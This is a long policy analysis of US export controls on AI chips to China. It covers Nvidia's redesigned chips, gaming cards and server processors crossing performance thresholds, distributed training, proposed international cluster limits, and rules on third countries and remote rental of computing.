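The government blocked nearly all H20 sales for about three months. In July 2025, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the administration said it would grant licences for the H20 and for AMD's equivalent. BIS kept the licence requirement but began approving applications in August, with 15 per cent of the sales proceeds going to the government.

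Neither the H20 nor the supercomputer rule had changed in the meantime. If the chip was dangerous in April because buyers could assemble thousands of them in one building, they could still do so in August, and taking a share of the sales revenue did nothing to prevent it. One can defend the reversal on other grounds, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips, but these are unrelated to the reason the government gave in April. In January 2026, BIS loosened the controls further by opening case-by-case review to the much stronger H200.

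The government can therefore tighten a limit in response to a redesigned chip and later relax it. In 2023 it responded to a redesign with a tighter rule. In 2025 it did so again but then largely gave way, and Nvidia kept a product that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025), it had "explicitly designed to comply".

### Compliance or circumvention?

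Nobody seriously claims that Nvidia broke the law with these chips. CSET says that Nvidia and other designers "legally developed" products below the thresholds. There is also a good case that they did what the government wanted, because one of the three aims CSIS identifies behind the 2022 and 2023 controls was to limit the damage to American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced chips in China. By publishing a limit, the government tells companies which products they may still sell, and a company that invests in such a product is relying on what the government said.

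The case against these chips is that buyers lost little from the changes. If a maker can alter a chip slightly, rename it and sell it for the use the control was meant to prevent, the control has failed, even if the sale is legal. BIS took roughly this view in 2023 when it referred to workarounds.

Both descriptions can be true of the same sale, because one is about the seller's conduct and the other is about the quality of the rule. The cases differ in whether the maker gave up the capability that the government had said it cared about. With the A800 and H800, it mostly did not. The A800 lost a third of its link speed and the H800 just over half, but neither lost any speed at AI arithmetic, and engineers could make up for part of the loss in software, as DeepSeek did. The 2022 limit was therefore badly drawn for the government's own purpose.

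The H20 is harder to judge. BIS said in 2023 that it was worried about training the most capable models, and the 2023 limit restricted that fairly well. A buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, and has to pay for the buildings and electricity to run them. The limit hardly restricted running models, because BIS had left memory out of the formula. Tencent has reportedly used H20s for training, which somewhat weakens the distinction between training and running models, but a company that trains on H20s is still at a large disadvantage.

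In *Part III*, the last of three reports on building verification devices into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that the 2023 revision "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips", so that widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention. They offer this as evidence that a technical threshold can work well enough for an international agreement, but grant that every threshold is imperfect and needs regular renegotiation. In April 2025, the month their report is dated, the US government restricted a chip that the 2023 revision had not covered.

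Their claim holds if "relevant" means the chips best suited to large training runs. After November 2023, American companies needed a licence to sell China any data-centre chip with computing power close to the H800's, and buyers who wanted one had to smuggle it or use it abroad. The claim fails for chips used to run models. Lawful redesign continued alongside smuggling and met this different need, with H20 sales reaching $4.6 billion in one quarter.

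### Three ways to break the cycle

BIS has tried adding parameters, setting limits further below the chip it is worried about, and writing to individual companies. The April 2025 requirement combined all three, but they have different effects, especially on how well a company can plan.

Adding parameters can catch a redesigned chip without catching every chip of similar speed, but the result depends on how the parameters combine. If a chip needs a licence only when it exceeds all of them, as in 2022, each new parameter gives designers another way to avoid the rule. If exceeding any one is enough, as in April 2025, each new parameter brings more chips under the rule, including some that are good at only one thing. Adding parameters also makes the rule harder to read. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the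 2022 version, and that others would break it unknowingly or refuse legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. Its answer to a question about link speed rather supports the complaint, because BIS wrote that it was keeping that measure in 3A090 when the new text drops it.

A seller can still check any existing chip against a list of published parameters. This is harder for a designer whose chip is two or three years from sale, because the parameters may change by then. A designer in 2022 could not have known that link speed would stop counting in 2023, or that memory speed would start counting in 2025.

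A wider margin between the limit and the best chips makes the best lawful chip less harmful, even if makers design right up to the limit. In 2022 BIS set its performance limit 4 per cent below the A100, so a maker had to give up almost no performance to comply. The working limit of 2,400 TPP, adopted in 2023, is 85 per cent below the H100. A fixed limit also gets stricter over time, because the best chips keep improving while the best uncontrolled chip does not. By 2025 Nvidia's fastest chip had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the policy change of early 2026 reduces that ratio to 3.54, the ratio of the B300 to the H200.

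Setting a limit with a wide margin is the best of the three options for planning, because BIS can leave the limit alone for years. It costs more in lost sales and covers more ordinary products, and it cannot fix a rule based on the wrong measure, as the H20's fast memory showed.

Letters are the quickest method because BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company by informing it, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. The buyer gets no warning and so has no time to stockpile. A letter can also name a particular chip, and BIS can send another if the maker changes the design. However, a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can keep selling a similar product until it receives its own letter.

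Letters are by far the worst option for planning. Nvidia built the H20 to fit a published formula, sold it for more than a year, and then learned within a week that it would need a licence indefinitely. Three months later the government changed its mind. Neither a company in that position nor its customers can tell whether its next design will be saleable. Urgency, the usual justification, is a fair reason to send a letter but a poor reason not to follow it with a public rule. BIS could have issued such a rule after the April letters, giving the three limits and the reasons for them. In June 2026, 14 months later, 3A090 still had the bands of October 2023, and an exporter who classified an H20 from that entry alone would have concluded that the chip needed no licence.

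## Gaming cards, ordinary processors and groups of weaker chips

A fixed limit covers more products over time, even if no company tries to get round it, because ordinary chips keep getting faster. BIS has kept its limit on total processing performance (TPP) at 4,800 since 2022. Some server processors and the most expensive gaming cards already fall within the controlled bands, although BIS did not intend to control either. Buyers can also combine many weaker chips to do the work of a few strong ones, which gives governments a reason to lower the limit and cover even more ordinary products.

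### Processors that crossed the limits by accident

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's ordinary software. CSET thinks BIS probably did not mean to control CPUs with 3A090. BIS left them out of its list of the types of chip it had in mind for 3A090, but named them in a separate, milder control that it updated at the same time. However, 3A090 applies to any chip that scores high enough, including CPUs.

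CSET compared more than 900 AI chip products with the BIS criteria. For most CPUs it had to calculate the speed itself:

Trillions of operations per second = operations per core per cycle × number of cores × clock speed in gigahertz ÷ 1,000

A core is one of the CPU's separate processing units, and the clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second, in billions. Multiplying the result by the bit length gives TPP.

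Four products appeared to need a full licence for China: Tesla's D1 and three versions of the Prodigy, from the start-up Tachyum. Tesla built the D1 to train its driving software, so it is effectively an AI chip, and Tachyum has postponed the Prodigy several times, so neither is good evidence that the rule covers ordinary business computers. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon processors, which companies buy for everyday servers, are better evidence. They fell in the lighter band, which qualifies for the licence exception.

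For some Xeons, the classification depends on which clock speed the exporter uses. The Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. All the cores can run together at 2.9 gigahertz, which gives a TPP of about 3,040 and puts the chip in the lighter band. At its base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, the TPP is about 1,990 and the chip needs no licence. CSET used the faster speed wherever it was available.

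These processors score so highly because their makers have added circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. These circuits make it practical to run some AI models without a separate AI chip. Alibaba Cloud advertised Intel's fifth-generation Xeons for that purpose, and the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia chips with Xeons for some applications. Exempting CPUs would therefore weaken the controls somewhat, because Chinese companies could run models on them and save their scarce AI chips for training.

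CSET expected more CPUs to exceed the limits as they improved. It also thought Intel and AMD would respond by switching off the matrix circuits in processors for China, and that Chinese buyers would start moving to domestic CPUs for fear of losing access to American ones. Losing those buyers would be expensive for Intel, which earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China.

The first prediction has come true. Intel's Xeon 6980P, released in September 2024, has 128 cores and can run them all at up to 3.2 gigahertz. At that speed, CSET's method gives it a TPP of about 6,700, which is above the 4,800 threshold for a full licence requirement. Its TPP is more than twice that of the 8592+, released nine months earlier, and a third higher than the A100's, although the A100's memory is more than twice as fast. At the 6980P's base speed of 2 gigahertz, its TPP is about 4,190, below the threshold.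 BIS does not appear to have exempted CPUs since then or told exporters which speed to use, though some pending bills would exclude CPUs.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls much further down the product range, but only at the manufacturing stage. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new checks for chip factories and packaging companies. A factory must presume that any logic chip made on a process of 16 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. Most recent phone and laptop processors are made on such processes. Previously, factories had to look for designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a test that CSET had warned would miss most CPUs.

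The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS in its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that buyers are unlikely to train AI on them. The presumption does not apply to shops or other resellers, so it adds paperwork for ordinary chips without requiring a licence for each sale.

### Two generations of gaming cards

Nvidia's fastest gaming cards crossed the 4,800 limit in 2022 and again in 2025. Each time the company made a slower version for China.

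| Card | Launch | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Treatment for China under the 2023 bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5,285 | 24 | 1,008 | Licence exception |
| RTX 4090D | December 2023 | 4,707 | 24 | 1,008 | No licence |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,704 | 32 | 1,792 | Licence exception |
| RTX 5090D | January 2025 | 4,750 | 32 | 1,792 | No licence |
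| RTX 5090DD | August 2025 | 4,750 | 24 | 1,344 | No licence |

The published rule sets no limit on power draw or on a gaming card's memory, although SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* attributes the restriction to limits on memory bandwidth, power draw and AI speed. A seller could still use the exception after notifying BIS, but that procedure is a poor fit for a product sold in shops, and a card with a total processing performance below 4,800 doesn't need it.

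Nvidia made the 4090D by disabling 11 per cent of the 4090's processing units, which also made it slightly slower in games. With the 5090D, it mainly reduced AI performance. According to TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025), the card has the same number of cores and the same clock speeds as the 5090, but its advertised AI speed is 2,375 trillion operations a second instead of 3,352. Those figures are for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Halving the lower one to remove sparsity and multiplying by four gives a TPP of 4,750, which is 1 per cent below the limit. The 5090D lost almost no gaming performance, so a chip can comply with a limit on AI arithmetic and still work well for games.

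A limit on memory speed harms gaming cards more, because games need fast memory too. The 5090D's memory was too fast for the unpublished limits of April 2025. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps GeForce RTX 5090 DD For China As Export-Compliant Model* describes reports that Nvidia then asked card makers to stop selling the 5090D in China. For its replacement, the 5090DD, Nvidia cut the amount of memory and its speed by a quarter each. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA to Launch China-specific GeForce RTX 5090DD in August* reported that the number of cores and the power draw would stay the same.

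The RTX 5090, which has less than half the TPP of the H200, also meets the limits that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review of sales to China. But the conditions in the Federal Register, such as laboratory checks on every shipment and screening of remote users, are meant for data centres. A shop selling single cards to gamers could hardly comply with them.

Excluding gaming cards by name is harder because people disagree about what counts as one. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) proposed exempting chips that anyone can buy from stock at retail and install without much help. That would spare gamers, but a company could also buy such cards by the thousand. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the problem of separating data-centre chips from consumer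 ones as partly intractable.

### When mid-range cards might reach 4,800

Nvidia's RTX 5070, a mid-range card released in March 2025, has a TPP of 1,976. How soon a card of its class reaches 4,800 depends on which growth rate one uses. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling time for the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips equivalent to growth of 62 per cent a year. They compare this with 36 per cent from Epoch AI, a research group that studied a wider range of AI hardware, and 23 per cent from Baily and colleagues, who included laptop and desktop cards.

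Mid-range cards themselves have improved much more slowly. The RTX 3070, released in October 2020, had a TPP of about 1,300, and TPP grew by only about 10 per cent a year from then to the RTX 5070. Nvidia's advertised AI speed more than doubled between the RTX 4070 and the 5070, but nearly all of that gain came from switching to 4-bit arithmetic. Because TPP accounts for bit length, it rose by only 6 per cent.

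| Growth rate | Increase a year | When a card like the RTX 5070 reaches 4,800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia data-centre chips | 62% | Early 2027 |
| AI hardware from several makers | 36% | Early 2028 |
| Graphics chips of all classes | 23% | Mid-2029 |
| Nvidia's mid-range gaming cards | 10% | About 2034 |

The last row is the best guide because it compares similar products using the measure in the rule, but its growth rate could prove too low if Nvidia gives its cheaper cards more AI capacity. More expensive cards will reach the 4,800 limit sooner. The RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600, so its successors would reach the limit around 2028 if TPP grew by 10 per cent a year. The 4,800 limit is therefore unlikely to cover most gaming cards soon, but a lower one could. A limit of 2,400 would cover the 5080 immediately and cards like the 5070 by about 2027.

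### Replacing 1,000 H100s with gaming cards

The usual reason for lowering a limit is that buyers can make up for weak chips by using more of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association saw no logical reason to demand a full licence for a dense data-centre chip with a TPP below 4,800 when faster gaming cards qualify for an exception. The RTX 4090D, which anyone can export to an ordinary Chinese buyer without a licence, provides a theoretical test of how well weaker chips can replace strong ones.

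It takes 3,364 of these cards to match the TPP of 1,000 H100s.

| | 1,000 H100s | 3,364 RTX 4090Ds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total TPP | 15.8 million | 15.8 million |
| Total memory (GB) | 80,000 | 80,700 |
| Total memory speed (GB/s) | 3.35 million | 3.39 million |
| Power for the chips or cards (megawatts) | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| Connection per chip or card (GB/s) | 900 | 64 |
| 16-bit speed in a common training mode (trillion operations a second) | 989,000 | 495,000 |

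The two groups are almost equal in arithmetic, memory and memory speed, so the gaming cards are a good substitute for running small models. A model with 8 billion weights of 8 bits each fits on one card, and each card can serve its own users without exchanging data with the others. The main drawback is that the electricity bill would be about twice as high.

Training is much harder on gaming cards. During training, chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. The H100 does this at full speed, while Nvidia's gaming cards do it at half speed. TPP doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only a chip's highest score. Matching the H100s in this mode takes about 6,700 cards, drawing 2.9 megawatts.

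Even that figure assumes that the cards never wait for data from one another. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory for each of a model's weights, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,120 gigabytes. That fits on 14 H100s or 47 gaming cards. With eight to a server, the H100s need two servers and the gaming cards six, so more of the gaming cards' traffic crosses the slower network between servers. Transfers within a server are also slower, with a gigabyte taking at least 31 milliseconds between two 4090Ds, compared with about 2 between two H100s.

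More hardware also means more breakdowns. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 1,000 chips would cause an interruption about every two days, and 6,700 would cause one every seven or eight hours. Gaming cards would probably fail more often, because their makers do not design them to run at full load for months.

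The purchase price is less of an obstacle. The newer 5090D launched at the equivalent of $2,251, so 6,700 of them would have cost about $15 million, while 1,000 H100s commonly sold for $25 million or more. Big companies still avoid gaming cards for large-scale AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) attributes this to legal as well as practical reasons. Nvidia's software licence, for example, forbids most data-centre use of its gaming cards, though this might not deter a buyer who is already evading export controls.

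BIS's supercomputer rule could already apply to such a cluster if the seller knew about it. The 3,364 cards can do about 247,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second, above the rule's limit of 200,000 trillion. The 1,000 H100s fall below the limit, at about 67,000 trillion, because the H100's advantage is in lower-precision arithmetic.

### Training across distant sites

A buyer who cannot assemble one large cluster might link several small ones over the internet. This is difficult because chips in a normal training run exchange results after every step, and internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre.

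The start-up Prime Intellect largely overcame this in late 2024 when it trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 servers across three continents. Each server worked alone for 100 steps before sharing its results, and sent them as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Together these changes cut traffic 400-fold. The servers spent 83 to 96 per cent of their time computing and used 36 to 41 per cent of their chips' peak speed, which would be respectable even in a single data centre.

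In 2025, Prime Intellect used computers around the world to improve the reasoning of a model with 32 billion weights. This kind of training suits scattered hardware because most of the work is generating answers, which each machine can do by itself. Also that year, researchers at another start-up, Pluralis, split models with billions of weights between cheap graphics cards connected at only 80 megabits a second, about the speed of a home connection. They compressed the traffic by up to 99 per cent and found that the models learned as well at each step as they would have in a data centre.

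These results weaken controls on the size of a single site more than controls on chips. INTELLECT-1 ran on servers with eight H100s each, so Prime Intellect still needed the best chips of the time. The Pluralis work comes closer to a way around chip limits, but it used models far smaller than the leading ones. The amounts of computing were also small. Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from the same year, took more than 600 times as many.

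BIS has partly allowed for this. Its November 2026 rule on remote access applies its limit of 12,000,000 TPP to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites that share resources and work as a unified whole. It is less clear whether that includes machines that have independent owners and exchange a file every hour or so. The rule also requires licences only for chips and computers already on the control list, so a foreign data centre made up entirely of RTX 4090Ds, which are not listed, could rent 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company without needing a licence under the rule.

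### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If a dangerous model takes 1,000 H100s to train today, at that rate it would take 500 in eight months and one in less than seven years. By then, three or four gaming cards would be enough. A government determined to keep that capability out of reach would have to control smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

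The calculation projects a past trend far ahead, and the trend may not hold for every ability. But it would have to be several times slower for a fixed limit to stay safe for decades.

Aarne and Petrie reply that controls need to keep up with the most advanced models, but governments can let older capabilities spread. Better algorithms also help developers who have large data centres, so those developers stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Aarne and Petrie also think it will probably never be feasible to train a leading model across large numbers of home computers. On this view, governments can concentrate on data centres and leave consumer cards uncontrolled.

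This is a good answer if the aim of the controls is to preserve a lead. It is less convincing if a model is dangerous at some fixed level of ability, because the better-equipped side then has to be able to block the harm as well as build a better model. A better model may make that possible for attacks on a computer network, but defending a population against a new disease is harder.

The answer is also weak for narrow military uses. CNAS estimated that leading models for specific tasks, such as recognising images or steering robots, needed only tens to hundreds of controlled chips, and that developers could build these models fairly cheaply on gaming cards. A limit aimed at the largest training runs would not stop that work. Controlling gaming cards would be a very costly way for BIS to try, and it would not cover the millions of cards people already own.

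Aarne and Petrie argue for exempting consumer products even under a strict international agreement, because governments could not realistically recall existing cards and restricting new ones would therefore do little to stop small groups. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice a company or state gathering enough cards to matter, and suggest asking distributors to prove that randomly sampled cards went to ordinary customers. They also assume that criminals with a few cards would have no powerful model to run on them, which is doubtful while companies let anyone download the weights of capable models.

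### Agreements that limit clusters

Some proposals for international agreements would limit the total computing power of a cluster instead of the speed of each chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for pausing the largest training runs and mentions 10²⁰ operations a second as a figure regulators often cite for cluster capacity. That is about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic or 100,000 in 16-bit, far more than a university or ordinary business owns.

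The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, proposed a much lower limit in a draft treaty in November 2025. Countries would have to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's threshold for banning a training run, but less than four months to match the computing used to train INTELLECT-1.

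54 RTX 4090Ds are equivalent to 16 H100s in TPP. A large internet café could have that many, and whether the agreement covered it would depend on whether gaming cards counted as AI chips and unconnected computers as a cluster.

The two limits would also require different kinds of monitoring. In a cluster of 50,000 H100s, the chips alone draw 35 megawatts, and inspectors could look for the buildings and power lines in satellite images. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers that together use about 20 kilowatts. A government could find those only if it knew who owned almost every chip.

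Al Ramiah and colleagues would get that knowledge from a worldwide chip register, records of each change of owner, identity checks on buyers and location checks after sale. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on chipmakers' sales records, followed by random inspections of data centres and chip factories. They think the census could cover most data-centre chips fairly easily because a few multinational companies own the great majority. However, a 16-chip limit would depend mainly on tracking the remaining owners.

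Random checks are also unlikely to detect tampering in a small group of devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, testing one device in every thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. For 16 devices, the same formula gives a 1.6 per cent chance.

Either limit would need regular revision. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a new model reaches a given level of performance with less computing than before. If the computing required kept halving every eight months, the panel would have to cut a limit of 16 H100s to one in under three years, and owners of a single server would then need monitoring too.

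## Third countries, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing

The first chip controls depended on where a shipment was going. In October 2022 an American seller needed a licence to send an A100 to Shanghai, but generally not to send one to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or to a Malaysian data centre that rented its chips to customers in Shanghai. BIS took four years to write rules for all these cases, and those rules imposed obligations on many companies that have no Chinese owner and no Chinese customers.

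### October 2023: 43 countries and the headquarters test

Under the 2022 rule, a seller could ship a chip from the United States to Dubai without a licence from BIS unless it knew the chip would go on to Shenzhen. In October 2023 BIS therefore required licences for 43 more countries. It chose them from groups already in its regulations, taking countries of concern for national security or missile technology and those under American arms embargoes, except for a few close partners. The new requirement covered Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, but not Singapore or Malaysia, two of Asia's main electronics hubs, because officials had drawn up the groups for other purposes.

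The headquarters test in the same rule dealt with subsidiaries. BIS based it on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, not where it is registered. This mattered because the parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) are all registered in the Cayman Islands. From November 2023, ByteDance needed a licence to buy H100s for a data centre of its own in Malaysia. The test did not cover companies that had moved their headquarters out of China or companies in which Chinese investors held a minority stake. It also applied only to whoever acquired the chips, so a Chinese company could still use chips that somebody else owned.

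Some Chinese companies were already renting access to AI chips. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, had rented access to A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. When the 2023 rules came out, CNAS (2023) listed cloud computing among the difficult issues that "remain unresolved". *All In*, an analysis by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, described BIS as "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service" and the rules as a big bet that resistance from industry and foreign partners would eventually give way. BIS expanded the controls 15 months later.

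### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last full week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licence requirement from listed countries to the whole world, which left no unlisted country for chips to pass through. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, also exempted many exports from this requirement, and how much a buyer could get depended on which of three tiers it belonged to.

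The top tier held fewer than twenty countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Companies headquartered in the top tier could receive chips within it without a licence. For some transactions, the buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside the top tier, which also ruled out renting access to them there.

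China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries made up the bottom tier, where BIS would normally refuse a licence. Everyone else was in the middle, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil, and for them BIS set quantities:

| Provision | Total TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shipment to a small buyer that needed prior notice to BIS | 3,200,000 | 202 |
| Most that one small buyer could receive in a year without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
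| Cap for a whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |

Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* is the source for the yearly allowance, and an article on the legal site JD Supra is the source for the notice requirement. A large company could avoid the country cap by becoming a "validated end user", a company BIS had vetted in advance. BIS split this programme in two. The version for companies from the top tier required them to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. BIS also extended the controls beyond the chips to something produced with them, the weights of the most advanced closed models.

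Both allies and companies objected to the rule. It put Belgium and Spain in the top tier but not Poland and Portugal, although all four belong to the European Union's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed reported that many American companies strongly opposed both the rule's content and the way BIS had made it. The firm said foreign companies that sought approval were in effect "voluntarily subjecting themselves to U.S. extraterritorial jurisdiction" in return for the best technology. It also reported a more favourable view, that the rule would redirect chipmakers' sales without reducing them and so might appeal to the incoming administration.

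In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

The country caps are hard to defend as a way of protecting the earlier controls. They limited how many chips could be diverted through India or Switzerland, but a cap that still allows 50,000 H100s does little to prevent diversion. The caps make more sense as a way to keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest allies. That may be a reasonable aim, but officials had not argued for it in 2022, and most of the buyers they restricted had done nothing to evade controls. The provisions on renting were much easier to justify as protection for an existing control. They lapsed along with the caps, and BIS published no general rule on renting for another 18 months.

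### May 2026: had the headquarters test lapsed?

Dropping the Diffusion Rule also cast doubt on the headquarters test from 2023. When BIS wrote the rule's worldwide licence requirement, it moved the headquarters test for the strongest chips into the same section of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes. The move covered only the stronger group of chips in 3A090, which includes the RTX 4090 as well as the B300. The weaker data-centre chips that qualify for the licence exception stayed under the old section. After BIS promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters had to work out whether it had also stopped enforcing the headquarters test for the strongest chips. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy B300s freely but still had to satisfy BIS's conditions to buy much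 weaker data-centre chips.

BIS said in May 2026 that the license requirement for advanced chips had applied all along to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. According to Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the agency reasoned that the headquarters test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so its promise not to enforce that rule covered only sales that did not involve these companies.

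BIS is surely right about what officials intended. Nobody had announced a plan to let Alibaba's foreign subsidiaries buy the best American chips. But exporters have to follow the text, and for the most powerful chips the only text in force was part of a rule that BIS had publicly disowned. BIS then waited a year before clarifying this.

The guidance also contains a concession that fits awkwardly with the claim that there was never a gap. BIS wrote that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators acting consistently with the regulations did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance. American export law ordinarily forbids anyone to use goods they know were exported without a required licence. If the requirement never lapsed, some operators may have been holding such goods, and the concession spared them an immediate shutdown.

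### Why renting was not an export

Renting stayed open for longer because BIS had put it outside the rules. In January 2009 the agency issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that nothing controlled leaves the provider's site, because the customer sends in data and instructions and gets back results. It took a similar view of software on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

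Controlling chip exports but not remote rental makes sense if the danger is that an owner could copy the hardware, take it apart or install it in a weapon, but much less sense if the danger is the model trained on it, because a renter can download the finished model and keep it. In May 2025 BIS warned that a licence might be necessary for chips bound for a provider that would train models for weapons programmes or military intelligence in China. Ordinary commercial customers could still rent. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a 2026 primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

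Many people also doubted that BIS had the power to regulate remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes this perceived gap in the agency's authority, which helped persuade the House of Representatives to pass a bill on 12 January 2026 that would let BIS control remote access directly. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expected cloud companies to need more customer checks and records of individual transactions.

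### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted under its existing powers in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It kept the licence requirement on the chip and made it depend on the chip's intended use, rather than declaring that renting is an export. A supplier now needs a licence to send listed chips or servers to a foreign data centre, in any country, if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position without overturning it.

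The rule doesn't seem to cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody exports the chips in them. The House bill is meant to cover them. For now, a Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Johor may still be able to rent them in Virginia.

In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the data centre's customers are. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership or control.

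The licence requirement continues after the sale. If a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to Tencent, it needs a licence at that point, even though the original shipment was lawful. Morrison Foerster note that this holds whether or not the company that now has the chips took part in the original sale. They add that BIS has removed the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts, so a foreign-made server containing a listed American chip is still subject to the rule.

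BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting outright. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption covers much of the ordinary business of TikTok and online shops. But the same chips can usually run language models, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which kind of software a server was running.

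Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS says that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that hopes to keep buying new chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it wants.

The legality of past rentals is disputed. Wiley states that before this rule, American export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips would have needed a licence. But Morrison Foerster report that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion therefore has reason to worry about its old contracts as well as its new ones.

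### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

Because the limit is a total, the number of chips it allows depends on the model:

| Chip | TPP | Smallest number above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 574 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 215 |

Nvidia sells its latest chips in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer could rent two full racks of B300-class chips from a data centre, but a third rack would exceed the limit.

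At 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, 758 H100s would need about four years to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which dates from 2024. The leading models of 2026 take far more computing. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training at any one site, but it allows smaller work. The same chips could train a model like the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in about eight months. They would also fill 94 servers, each with enough memory to run a model with 500 billion 8-bit weights.

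The formula slightly favours older chips. Because the B300's score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, a customer who rents B300s up to the limit gets about a third less 16-bit speed than one who rents H100s up to the same limit. Total memory bandwidth is also about a third lower. BIS may not mind if Chinese customers end up on older hardware, but its stated aims don't require this.

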